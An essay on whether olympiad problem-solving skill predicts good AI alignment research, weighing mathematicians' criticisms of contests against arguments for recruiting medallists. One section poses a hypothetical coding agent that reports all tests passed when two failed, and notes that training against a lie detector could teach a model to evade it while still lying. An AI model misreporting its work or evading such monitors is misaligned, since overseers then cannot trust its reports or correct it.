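# Contest Skill and Research Skill in AI Alignment: Solving Set Problems and Finding New Ones

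## Contest problems, research problems and alignment work

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Some of its researchers, and many of the people it has tried to recruit, first stood out in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Those contests reward fast, correct answers to puzzles that someone else has fully stated. Alignment has relatively few such puzzles, and its researchers still disagree about what the central problem is. Anyone who hires, funds or trains alignment researchers therefore has to judge whether people chosen for speed on fully stated puzzles suit the field.

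A field is preparadigmatic when its members do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and alignment researchers often apply the term to their own field. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how the parts of the field fit together, because many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations. People can learn what number theorists are working on without such interviews.

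Research in any field involves both problem solving and problem finding. Problem solving means answering a question that someone has already stated. Problem finding means deciding which question to ask, and stating it so that an answer would matter and people could recognise one. Problem finding is closely related to research taste, the judgement about which directions are promising, how to scope them and when to drop them. Contests measure problem solving, but people disagree about how much they also reveal about problem finding and research taste.

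### Three contests

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six school students from more than 110 countries. According to the IMO, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Markers score each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the roughly 600 contestants win a medal each year, but only a few, and sometimes none, get a perfect score.

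By the time contestants see an IMO problem, someone has solved it and the jury has decided how to grade it. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), countries submit proposed problems with their solutions, and the problems should be new to competitions. A jury of team leaders picks six and approves the marking schemes. Contestants may submit written questions to the jury only during the first half hour of each paper.

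The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart. Under the 2026 rules, contestants have five hours on each of two days to solve three tasks worth 100 points each. Software runs each submitted program on a series of test cases, within time and memory limits, and reports a score during the contest. Contestants can submit up to 50 attempts per task. They may ask only yes-or-no questions about a task, and the organisers generally answer only to correct or clarify wording they judge to be wrong, ambiguous or confusing.

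The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a contest for undergraduates in North America, which MIT's *Putnam Competition* page describes as "constructed to test originality as well as technical competence". Students have two three-hour sessions on a single day to solve twelve problems, each worth ten points according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* (2025). The problems are so hard that the median score among 4,335 students was 2 out of 120, and the top score was 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

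A contestant may well have to come up with a new idea, not just apply drilled methods. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, the research group Epoch AI judged that the easier IMO problems need little beyond careful proof and a good knowledge of the contest curriculum, but that the harder ones also demand abstraction, creativity and long chains of steps.

### One contest problem, worked in full

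Take any n + 1 different whole numbers between 1 and 2n. Show that one of them divides another.

The problem is number 8 on a sheet for MIT's Putnam training seminar, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Pigeonhole Problems* (2007). If n is 5, the task is to pick six numbers from 1 to 10. Someone looking for a counterexample might start with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, none of which divides another. But the sixth number must then come from 1 to 5, and each of those divides a number already picked. For example, 3 divides 6 and 4 divides 8. There are 210 ways to pick six numbers from ten, and the statement covers every n, so trial and error cannot prove it.

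The proof relies on one observation, that every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number. For example, 12 is 4 × 3, 8 is 8 × 1, and 7 is 1 × 7. We call the odd factor the number's odd part. Numbers up to 2n have only n possible odd parts (1, 3, 5, ..., 2n − 1), so any n + 1 of them must include two with the same odd part. The larger of those two is the smaller times a power of 2, so the smaller divides the larger. For n = 5, the numbers from 1 to 10 fall into five groups, {1, 2, 4, 8}, {3, 6}, {5, 10}, {7} and {9}, and any six of them must include two from the same group.

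Mathematicians call the counting step the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons. Purdue University's *Problem of the Week* (2012) gives the whole argument in four sentences. Finding it takes longer, and Derksen's *Problem Set 4* takes students through the search. The n + 1 in the statement is a hint to look for n boxes. For any two numbers in the same box, one should divide the other, so each box should be a chain in which every number divides the next. The longest such chain is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The smallest number it leaves out is 3, which starts the chain 3, 6, 12 and so on. The next chain starts with 5, and the remaining boxes follow the same pattern.

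The solver started with a lot of information. The word "show" meant that the statement was true, and the solver could tell when the proof was finished, since a proof either covers every case or does not. School arithmetic was enough, and in both courses the title of the sheet named the principle to use. Less obviously, someone had already worked out the smallest count of numbers for which the claim holds. With n numbers instead of n + 1 it is false, because none of the n numbers from n + 1 to 2n divides another.

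MIT's sheet leaves a little of that last job to the student by including the question of whether the result is best possible. The mathematician Paul Erdős went much further. In *Some Extremal Problems on Divisibility Properties of Sequences of Integers* (1981), he recalled proving the same fact decades earlier, remarked that the proof was easy, and turned to harder related problems. One was how large a set of numbers up to some limit N can be if no number in it divides the product of two others. The primes up to N meet this condition. Erdős had shown that the largest possible set has only slightly more members than the set of primes, with the difference growing like N^(2/3)/(log N)². He came up with that question himself by altering an old one and judging that the new version was worth working on.

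Judging which research problems are worth working on is hard to reduce to a rule. *Problem Solving and Research* (Khovanova and Stanley, 2009) recommends generalising from known problems, but sees no good reason to do so at random, and tells students to ask how a new problem would help mathematics advance. The two mathematicians add that a research problem may have no solution and may take years, so a counterexample that disproves an idea counts as progress. Even a mathematician who picks a bad question usually knows what an answer would look like, but alignment researchers often lack that knowledge too.

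### A question that is not yet a problem

A company's coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, when in fact two had failed. Before anyone can work on the question "is this AI system lying to us?", they have to decide several things.

One question is what counts as a lie. In ordinary speech, a liar says something he believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. Applying this definition to a language model requires a stand-in for "believes." A researcher could say that the model believes the tests failed if it gives that answer when asked another way, if its written reasoning mentions the failure, or if a classifier trained on its internal activity can recover the fact. These criteria can give different results for the same report. A definition also has to deal with honest mistakes, statements that are true but misleading, and failures that the agent leaves out of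 its report.

Researchers also have to choose which systems to work on. A method that works well on a chatbot answering trivia questions might fail on an agent that has been working alone for two days, or on later models that can tell when someone is testing them. Researchers who worry mainly about future systems will choose differently from an engineer with a product to fix this week.

Evidence is even harder to get. The IOI's grader has the right output for every test case, but a researcher testing a lie detector has to find examples of lies. The easy way is to instruct a model to lie, because the researcher then knows which statements are deliberately false. However, a high score on these examples does not show that a model told to lie resembles one that has come to deceive on its own.

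Finally, someone has to specify what the answer is for, because a tool that is good enough for one use could be useless for another. An investigator looking into one incident can use a slow method that works on a single transcript. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a method that rarely misses. Developers who want to train a model against the detector, penalizing it whenever the detector fires, need much more than that, since training could teach the model to evade the detector while still lying.

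Once researchers have made these choices, the task starts to look like a contest problem. They might have 10,000 statements that they know to be true or false, with a record of the model's internal activity for each one, and need to build a classifier that catches nine in ten of the false statements and raises few false alarms. A good contestant would be used to this kind of task, apart from not knowing whether any such classifier exists. But by this stage, the researchers have already made or avoided most of the possible mistakes. If they chose a poor definition, even an excellent classifier will detect something nobody needed to detect.

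Contests also depend on problem finding, but the people who propose and select the problems do it months before the exam, and contestants never see that work. Alignment often has no committee to do this, so the person who works on a problem has to state it first.

### What "suits alignment" can mean

Some alignment work differs from the lying question. Agent foundations is the most conceptual kind, and its practitioners use mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals and reasoning are, in order to understand advanced AI in general. Other people start with a vague concern and design an experiment to investigate it. A great many run experiments that have already been designed. They run a known evaluation on a new model, clean the data and find out why the code crashed. The field also needs people to check proofs.

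A claim that contest winners suit alignment could mean that they do good work on well-scoped tasks that others give them, or that they are good at working out what the tasks should be. It could also mean that a programme that recruits medallists ends up with better researchers than one that spends the same effort looking for something else. One of these claims can be true without the others. A medallist might be a superb experimenter but never propose a direction worth following, and a team with plenty of directions and too few experimenters would still be right to hire that person. Evidence that former contestants write correct code quickly is highly relevant to whether they do well-scoped tasks well, but barely relevant to whether they choose good tasks.

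### Who is competition-trained

Here, "competition-trained" describes people who trained for contests like these and placed well. The term describes their history and does not measure their current ability. People without the label may never have had a school or coach to enter them in a contest.

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, is probably the best-known case. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2008 records that he won a silver medal with 23 points, the lowest score on a strong team of six. He got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and no points on problems 3 and 6, which organisers usually intend to be the hardest. MIT lists him as receiving honorable mentions in the Putnam in 2009, 2010 and 2011. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who has worked on AI safety, was on MIT's Putnam team in 2010, when it came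 second, and in 2011, when it came fifth.

Jacob Tsimerman won gold medals at the IMO in 2003 and 2004, the second with a perfect score, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026 he received the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, and announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. He regards safety as the most important issue of our time, according to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He has also said that problem solving makes up almost all of mathematical research, so he disagrees with those who treat it as the lesser half. His move is too recent to show how well a record like his carries over to alignment.

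Three examples show that such people exist, but not much more. They are known partly because they are eminent, and nobody keeps a list of medallists who tried alignment and gave it up, or of leading alignment researchers who never entered a contest. There seems to be no published count of contest backgrounds in the field. A survey could produce one without much difficulty, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. The closest existing count is *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, a tally by the blogger xquant, which lists OpenAI among the medallists' top four employers. But the tally starts from medallists rather than alignment researchers, and it doesn't show which of those at OpenAI work on alignment, which is only one of many kinds of work there. It also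 leaves out anyone whose medal came from the IOI.

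## The case that contests select for the wrong ability

Little is known about how many contest winners work on alignment, so people have mostly argued about what contests measure. Mathematicians began that argument long before anyone worked on alignment. Some complain that contests miss something important, and others that contests do damage.

### What mathematicians hold against contests

In 1926 the mathematician G. H. Hardy called for the abolition of the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's honours examination in mathematics, which he had taken and helped to reform. He thought an exam could fairly test industry, understanding and reasonable intelligence, up to about the level of a decent second-class degree (*G H Hardy and the Mathematical Tripos*, 1926). But the Tripos was also supposed to identify initiative, imagination and originality. Hardy argued that the only test of originality in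 mathematics is to do original work, which nobody can ask of a 22-year-old under exam conditions. He said the exam therefore becomes a kind of game, and students prepare for it by learning "a series of stunts and tricks".

He thought the top mark was, to some extent, a sign of someone out of the ordinary. But in the many academic appointments he had helped to make, he could remember exam records being used only to confirm that a candidate who already looked weak was weak.

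Hardy's argument applies to modern contests too, even though their hardest problems call for real ideas. A contestant who finds a clever idea in an hour and a half is original in one sense, but the person who proposed the problem had already found an idea that worked. The tricks in contest problems may also have got worse. Tanya Khovanova, an IMO gold medallist who now runs a research programme for school students, explains in *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026) why she stopped liking competitions. Before the internet, organisers in different countries could reuse each other's best ideas. Now the solution to an interesting problem is online within an hour, so every contest needs new problems, and she thinks it is hard to keep finding elegant ones.

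Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, spoke to contestants at the closing ceremonies of the 2001 IMO, held in Washington on 13 July according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2001 IMO address by Andrew Wiles*. In the extract reprinted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a collection of quotations, he names scale and novelty as the two main differences between contests and research. Contestants race the clock and each other, but a real theorem can take months or years and needs stamina and a different kind of character. In research, he adds, "you don't know for sure what you are trying to prove", or whether it is true.

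Wiles's own career complicates the second point a little. Khovanova and Stanley suggest that he might be the ultimate problem solver, because Fermat's statement had been open for centuries before he proved it. But he still had to find the intermediate statements that would lead to an answer, with no guarantee that any of them was true. So a researcher may need to do a lot of problem finding even when someone else has set the goal.

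Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, puts strategy above speed in a passage from *Mathematics: A Very Short Introduction*, which the same collection reprints. He defines a genius as someone who can do easily, and at a young age, what almost nobody else can do without years of practice. By that definition, he says, Wiles is very clever but not a genius. Wiles needed courage, patience, wide knowledge, luck and, above all, strategic ability, by which Gowers means picking promising problems, dropping an approach at the right moment, and outlining an argument before filling in the details. This is close to what alignment researchers call research taste. Contestants have little chance to show it, since the jury has chosen the problems and a contestant who gives up on one loses an hour of work at most.

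Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, adds that the differences go deeper than the university-level concepts that the IMO leaves out. He draws his examples from Ramsey theory, an area that has supplied both kinds of problem. (A companion chapter, Smirnov's *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?* (2011), shows similarities as well as differences.)

A standard example from Ramsey theory shows the contrast. If any two people are either friends or strangers, then any group of six includes three who are all friends or all strangers. One of the six, Ann, must have at least three friends or at least three strangers among the other five. Suppose she has three friends. If any two of them are friends with each other, they form a trio of friends with Ann, and if no two are, the three are all strangers. The same argument works with the words swapped if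 she has three strangers. A good contestant could find that proof in minutes. The general question is how many people it takes to guarantee a group of *k* who are all friends or all strangers. Results from the 1930s and 1940s put the answer between roughly 1.4^*k* and 4^*k*, and for decades mathematicians barely narrowed the gap. Anyone considering that question has to decide whether to attack it directly, try a weaker version or leave it alone.

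Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal at 13 and later a Fields Medal, gives contest training a modest role in research. On his old advice page, *On requests for career advice*, he writes that someone with olympiad training might finish individual steps of a research problem quickly, but that most of the solution is likely to come from reading the literature, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples. He advises students to enjoy competitions without neglecting the more boring parts of their education, which he says turn out to be more useful.

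William Thurston, another Fields medallist, was more worried about people who don't do well in contests. He wrote in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that competitions are fun and educational for those who do well, but that they favour quickness over depth, and puzzles with a hidden trick over problems that need persistence. This discourages people who are slower or less practised but might do well with more time. He compared contests to spelling bees. Spelling is somewhat related to good writing, but a state champion may have no talent for writing, and some fine writers can't spell. Thurston also thought contest skills were probably even less relevant for people who do not become mathematicians, a group that includes many alignment researchers.

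In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles* (1986), Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, recalled feeling slow and clumsy beside his peers. He wrote that many of them picked up new ideas as if at play, and that he was little like the bright student who wins prestigious competitions. Most of these more brilliant people became distinguished mathematicians, but thirty years later he judged that they had not left a very deep mark on the subject, because they had worked within a context set out by others and had never wanted to disturb it.

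This remark fits a preparadigmatic field best, but it is weak evidence about contests. Grothendieck was comparing his peers with himself, and almost any group of mathematicians would look unoriginal by that standard. He thought everyone was born with the capacity to be alone, and he blamed his peers' milieu, not competitions, for their losing touch with it.

People often say that olympiads are not research. In *against the research vs olympiads mantra* (2016), the olympiad coach Evan Chen complained that he heard this only when someone was belittling medallists.

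### Yudkowsky's version for alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment, makes a harsher argument in item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The item is about "geniuses" from fields with tight feedback loops, where people find out right away whether a result is good. He does not mention contests, but they fit this description better than any research field does, since the IOI's software scores programs while the contest is still running.

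Yudkowsky gives three reasons for doubting that such people would do great alignment work. They might not do as well without tight feedback. They chose a field where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed it more somewhere else. And they probably lack what he calls the "mysterious gears", because almost everyone lacks them. The previous item suggests he means the ability to notice lethal difficulties without someone else arguing you into it. He says he does not know how to train this ability.

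The argument about feedback does the most damage to the case for selecting people by contest. It is a stronger version of Wiles's point about novelty, because a mathematician can at least check a finished proof, whereas Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure of alignment to be fatal. The argument about choosing a legible field hardly applies to a 16-year-old who enters an olympiad, because they are not turning down more important work to do so.

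The right ability is rare in any group, so its rarity does not count against medallists in particular. To use made-up numbers, suppose that one person in 100,000 has it, but one IMO medallist in 1,000 does. A recruiter would then be disappointed by 999 of every 1,000 medallists hired, even though a medallist would be a hundred times more likely to have the ability than a person chosen at random.

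Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. He concedes that exceptionally talented people are more likely than a random person to make core contributions, especially if they are still in their 20s, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. But he rejects the idea of paying "legible geniuses" $5 million each and expecting great alignment work in return. He writes that they probably don't know where the real difficulties are and can't tell good work from bad. He says the funders can't tell either unless he evaluates everything for them, which he doesn't have the stamina to do.

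If he is right about that, a bad hire is harder to detect in alignment than in mathematics. People notice when a mathematician proves nothing, but an alignment researcher might publish for years on problems chosen only because they are tractable, a habit known as streetlighting. Yudkowsky would have somewhat more hope if funders separated credible promises of big money for anyone who produces good work, paid afterwards, from money paid in advance to people who might produce it. Prizes would spare funders from guessing who is promising, whether from medals or anything else, but someone would still have to recognise the good work.

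Yudkowsky's argument also makes him the judge of good work. In the next item, he writes that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the list from scratch, without prompting. A researcher who thinks half the list is wrong would presumably fail this test, however good their reasons. People who rate the field's progress more highly than he does therefore have less reason to believe that recruits and funders can't recognise progress. This objection doesn't affect the point about feedback, which depends only on alignment researchers getting slower and less reliable answers than contestants do.

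Some contest winners share the doubt. In an online discussion of hiring for technical AI safety, one IMO medallist said that getting to the IMO shows some kind of intelligence, and maybe even ability in mathematical research, but was not convinced that much of it transfers to other research. One of the medallist's professors, who also won an IMO medal, doubted that it shows even ability in mathematical research. These are two people's impressions, but neither had a reason to play down their own medal.

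### Many ideas and a weak check

The online essay *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* starts from item 40 and tries to identify the missing ability. It separates two clusters of abilities. The first is roughly what IQ tests measure, including working memory, speed, accuracy and pattern recognition. The second is "consistency of world model", which means building deep models over long periods, noticing even small contradictions in them, and finding the concepts and questions crucial to a problem. The essay gives Tao and John von Neumann as examples of people near the human limit on the first cluster, and Albert Einstein as an example for the second.

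The essay links the first cluster to generating ideas and the second to verifying them. It quotes a remark by Yudkowsky, recalled from a podcast, that the problem is a broken verifier rather than too little "suggestive power". On this view, a brilliant newcomer to alignment would produce many ideas but be poor at telling which matter.

A small calculation shows why a weak check would do so much harm. Suppose the true values of someone's ideas follow a bell curve, and the person judges each idea with some random error and pursues the one that looks best. All quantities are in standard deviations of true value.

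| Ideas considered | Typical error in judging them | How good the chosen idea looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

In this simple model, the person with 100 ideas and poor judgement chooses a worse idea than the person with ten ideas and better judgement, and greatly overrates it. But if both have equally poor judgement, the person with 100 ideas chooses a better one. Having more ideas is never a handicap in itself, but it becomes one if people act on how good the chosen idea looks, for example by releasing a dangerous system because its safety method seems excellent.

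A reply to the essay objects that the two abilities are not fully separate, because wisdom also changes which ideas a person generates. A merely clever person looks for plans that exploit weak spots in the check they face, while a wise person proposes plans that don't depend on those weak spots. If so, cleverness could do more harm than the calculation allows, because the errors would not be random.

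It is less clear how far any of this applies to contest winners. Contests do exercise one kind of verification, since IMO contestants have no software to tell them their score and must judge for themselves whether a proof has a gap. But they never have to check whether the theorem was worth proving. In the example of the lying coding agent, a medallist might be quicker than most to see that a classifier's test results were flawed, but no quicker to see that the definition of lying was wrong.

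The essay leaves open whether a motivated 20-year-old Tao with excellent mentors could learn to do this. It guesses that trainable techniques exist, that they would help people with very high IQs most, and that von Neumann would have come out of such training more competent than Einstein. If these guesses are right, a recruiter should want to find contest winners and train them. However, the essay doesn't name a training method that has been tested.

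### Insufficient or harmful

Most of these arguments show that contest skill is not sufficient for research. Someone who picked researchers by medals alone would pick many who lack the stamina, strategy or independence the work requires. But this doesn't show that a medal is a bad sign. Airlines are right to require an eye test for pilots, even though it measures very little of what makes a good pilot.

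A few critics make the stronger claim that contests do harm. Hardy said that the reputation of Cambridge mathematics fell as the Tripos became more prestigious in the nineteenth century, and that the mathematics revived as the exam lost its glamour. He called the correlation "large and negative". But this is one university over one century, in which a great deal else changed. His explanation is more convincing. Students spent long hours on exam technique when they could have been learning modern mathematics, and Hardy says he came out of two years of it ignorant of the rudiments of his profession.

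Even so, Hardy admitted that by 1926 the exam did little harm to the ablest students, who could get top marks without much special effort. One friend of his, who realized as an undergraduate that Tripos mathematics was not real mathematics, put off his mathematical education for two years to master the exam. He came first and later earned a very high reputation in research. Hardy thought the lasting damage fell on tired tutors and on slightly less gifted students, who wore themselves out trying to turn a comfortable second into a marginal first.

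Other critics worry about habits. In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?* (2007), Tao warns that people who find solutions too easily may not learn to work hard, ask dumb questions or be patient with difficult problems. He is talking about talent, however, and a talented student who avoids contests will find schoolwork just as easy. Contests may even help such students, since the Putnam is hard enough that the typical score is close to zero. Khovanova and Stanley come closer to blaming contests. They warn that people used to "instant gratification" may find research frustrating and give up on a problem too early. But they tell students to adjust their expectations, so they evidently think students can.

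The habit most relevant to alignment is accepting a question as given. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how students given a problem about an oil pipe treat it as an exercise in calculus. The students, several of whom had been in olympiads, had spent thousands of hours on problem sheets, and their teachers asked them to consider whether anyone had ever taught them to question what they were solving. This is a plausible account of how training could weaken problem finding, but it comes from classroom discussions with no comparison group. Any such effect would also come from school and university mathematics as a whole, so the account gives no reason to prefer a mathematics graduate without medals to one with them.

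Thurston describes harm to people who leave mathematics. If contests convince slow, deep thinkers that they have no gift for the subject, an alignment programme that recruits through contests will miss them. That would be a loss even if every medallist it hired did well. Yudkowsky's complaint about work that nobody can evaluate is also about harm to the field, and it would apply to any large intake of clever newcomers, whether or not they had won medals.

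Showing that contest training itself makes people worse at research would require comparing people of similar ability who had different amounts of training. Students who just make the cutoff for an Olympiad training camp, for example, differ little from those who just miss it, apart from the extra training. If those admitted went on to propose fewer questions of their own, or to give up sooner on slow projects, the training would be a likely cause, since the prestige and contacts that come with a place would probably have the opposite effect.

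A different study could test whether medallists are less likely to do good alignment research than other able candidates. A research programme could admit some people for their contest records and others for, say, their independent projects, and after a few years ask experienced researchers to rate everyone's work without knowing how each person was admitted. The ratings would be the weak point, because if Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can recognise good alignment work, few raters could confirm that medallists fail to produce it.

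## The case for recruiting contest winners

In 2012, MIRI was looking for people as good at mathematics as IMO medallists, ten years before its co-founder Yudkowsky argued against paying "legible geniuses" to work on alignment. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, hoped to host a team that would develop "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that is safe and good for humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, described the people he wanted in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012).

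Muehlhauser thought the researchers had to be highly intelligent and especially skilled in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would need to create a lot of new mathematics. They also had to be trustworthy, since most of the work would be on AI designs that could be dangerous in the hands of people who cared less about safety. They had to be altruistic, because humanity's fate might depend on them, and determined, because the problem was hard. They had to care enough about AI risk that a hedge fund or Google couldn't lure them away, along with what they knew. And they had to be unusually rational, partly to avoid philosophical confusions.

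### Select for what is hardest to teach

Muehlhauser thought the number of people who already met all these requirements might be close to zero, so the institute would have to create some. He proposed starting with people who had enough mathematical ability, because he thought this was even harder to change than the other qualities. The institute would then teach them about AI risk and rationality and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. From those it would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined, try them out for three months, and keep the best.

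The order of these steps is the strongest part of the case. An employer who can teach one quality but not another should select for the one they can't teach. A medal only gets someone through the first of several filters, so the plan can work even though many medallists would make poor researchers.

The plan has a problem, however, if some other necessary quality is just as hard to teach and even rarer. Yudkowsky later wrote that he didn't know how to train people to notice lethal difficulties for themselves. If nobody else knows either, recruiters should look for that ability first and mathematical ability second. Muehlhauser offered no evidence about how fixed each quality is, and said only that some training in altruism and determination might be possible.

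In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), he wrote that the institute wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not settled into careers, and were better at inventing mathematics. Readers disputed the last reason. One cited a 1988 review which found that mathematicians' output peaked at around 30 but the average quality of their contributions did not change with age. The same reader also recalled once citing studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. The other two reasons, which don't depend on how mathematicians age, are more convincing.

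Muehlhauser also wanted to write a list of open problems in Friendly AI, so that even people who didn't think AI risk mattered would find something they wanted to solve. This suggests that the institute would state the problems and brilliant newcomers would solve them. One reader of the team post understood the plan as one philosophical thinker surrounded by mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch that person's mistakes. The reader would have preferred about half of each, or a balance of skills in every recruit, and wanted people who strongly suspect that every idea has flaws. A team of excellent problem solvers might never notice if the list contained the wrong problems.

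Other readers doubted that the work needed new mathematics. One pointed out that the Wright brothers had relied on a wind tunnel and very little mathematics, and concluded that recruiting contest winners was the wrong way to find the inventors of advanced AI. Another replied that a team without mathematicians might overlook an essential tool, as it might have overlooked public-key cryptography. A third said that many of the problems were still poorly defined, and that existing mathematics might be enough to solve them. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models, so Muehlhauser's stated reason for wanting mathematicians applies to less of the field than he expected. The case for recruiting medallists to do this experimental work depends on their being good at more than mathematics.

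### Other ways to spot a talented teenager

One reader asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had won a medal in another science olympiad and remembered the questions as quite easy. Another reader quoted Thurston's comparison of contests to spelling bees. Muehlhauser answered that he had asked for people at the level of medallists, not for medals, and that the IMO was not the only good predictor of elite mathematical ability. A commenter who seemed to speak for the institute asked if anyone knew a better sign of raw ability than the IMO, the Putnam, or a perfect score at an early age on the math section of the SAT, the US college admissions test.

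When someone suggested original research as an alternative to contests, a defender of contests replied that few teenagers get the chance to do any, and that people on graduate admissions committees considered most teenagers' research bad. Even when the research was good, it was hard to tell how much credit the student deserved. The defender had heard of one programme in which the adviser worked out the whole project in advance and led students through it like a series of exercises. A prize for such a project partly rewards the adviser's choice of problem. The Putnam, the SAT and the contests that lead to the American IMO team, by contrast, are standardised and widely available.

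This is a good argument for contests as a test of problem solving, but it also supports the critics. If a project's success depends heavily on someone's careful choice of problem, choosing problems is a large part of research, and contests don't test it. Neither record shows whether a 17-year-old can find a good question, though the contest result is at least the student's own work.

"Widely available" is also relative. One commenter thought that success at the IMO almost required a middle-class family and a relative or teacher who noticed the child's talent. The commenter had known two medallists at university, and both had been tutored early and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Another said that many top scorers train alone and that websites have made this easier. Those websites don't help students who have never heard of olympiads, though.

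An instructor at SPARC, a summer programme in rationality for mathematically gifted school students, thought a recruiter can accept missing many able people if the ones who turn up are able. The instructor, who from the context must be Paul Christiano, wrote that the IMO, the IOI and their qualifying rounds miss most people of comparable intelligence, but have far fewer false positives than almost any other outside indicator "until research careers begin in earnest".

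He also guessed that people at the institute used the phrase "IMO medal-winning level" instead of something like "top 0.01%" partly to avoid being precise, and partly because it reflected well on the people already involved. He called himself a very marginal medallist and said that if things had gone slightly differently, people like him would usually have won no medal. If so, recruiters who treat the medal itself as a threshold are relying heavily on luck.

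### Unlike research, but still a predictor

A commenter on *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* gave the most direct reply to Wiles, Thurston and the others. The commenter agreed that contests are quite different from research, but thought they still predicted success in research mathematics amazingly well compared with anything else known about people of that age. The commenter added that pencil-and-paper IQ tests predict car accident rates and even success as a comedian, although they involve neither driving nor telling jokes.

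The logic of recruiting contest winners is sound, because a test can predict performance at a quite different task if the same ability helps with both. However much contests and research differ, only data on what contestants go on to do can settle how well success in one predicts success in the other.

When the compiler of the quotations asked for a more precise claim, the commenter suggested that if you had to choose 100 children so that at least one would win a Fields Medal, the youngest and highest-scoring IMO gold medallists would probably do. This is a bold claim about the top of mathematics, but it would hold even if the other 99 never won the medal.

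The commenter also questioned the mathematicians' testimony, since people who want to encourage students with low scores, or to make sure that students with high scores go on to learn research mathematics, are not trying above all to be accurate. Eminent people may also play down their early successes out of modesty, or because they no longer need them. This is a fair point about Wiles, who was addressing a hall full of contestants, and about Tao's advice to students, but it hardly applies to Hardy, who wanted to abolish an exam. A speaker's motives also matter only when we have to take the speaker's word for something, and anyone can check that contestants know their problems have solutions.

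The compiler's better reply was that great mathematicians with a strong record as advisers, such as Michael Atiyah or Thurston himself, could surely predict a student's future better by talking to the student for a few hours than by looking at olympiad scores. That is plausible, but such advisers can talk to only a limited number of students. As a made-up example, suppose 200,000 students enter a contest, and their scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later research ability, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose an adviser's judgement has a correlation of 0.6, but the adviser has time for only 400 conversations.

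| How the recruiter picks 20 students | Their average research ability, in standard deviations above the average entrant |
|---|---|
| Top 20 contest scores | 1.2 |
| Adviser's favourites among 400 random entrants | 1.2 |
| Adviser's favourites among the 400 top scorers | 2.1 |

In this simple model, which assumes bell curves and independent errors, the contest does as well as the adviser because it covers 500 times as many students. Using the contest to decide whom the adviser should meet works much better than either alone. Muehlhauser's plan, which ended with a three-month trial, was roughly similar.

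The model assumes that the adviser can recognise research ability. This is more plausible for Atiyah than for anyone in alignment, because he could look back on decades of students whose theorems other mathematicians had checked. If Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can recognise good alignment work, an adviser's judgement of newcomers may be no more reliable than a contest score, in which case the second stage would add much less.

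### What one funder was willing to pay for

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its grant report *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka recommended $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about scientific thinking, to about 650 contestants at the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. A private donor paid for the books before the fund's parent organisation had decided on the grant, so the fund's money was never used.

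Habryka thought that mathematics olympiads select strongly for IQ, and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants were also young enough to change course, since many had not yet chosen a university. At SPARC events he had met students who were altruistic, helpful to one another and ambitious to improve their own thinking, and he expected olympiad culture to be at least somewhat similar. This inference is a little weak, because students who choose to attend a rationality camp are probably more interested in such things than other contestants. He thought the weakest link was the team handing out the books, whom he didn't know.

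Habryka's claim that olympiads select only weakly for creativity matters because creativity is probably the closest of his three qualities to problem finding. But giving out the book cost only about $43 per contestant. If one contestant in a thousand went on to do important work because of it, that would be $43,000 for each such person.

In the same round, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on how to stop AI systems from having large side effects. His reasons had nothing to do with contests. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, but had started thinking about important sub-problems long before finishing the usual background reading. He had sought feedback early and soon made original contributions. Habryka doubted that this line of research would solve the core problems, and relied on other researchers who were excited about it. An olympiad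 result was a good enough reason to give someone a book, but Turner had a track record and his grant involved much more money than the price of a book, so Habryka looked at how he chose and approached problems.

### What contestants get out of it

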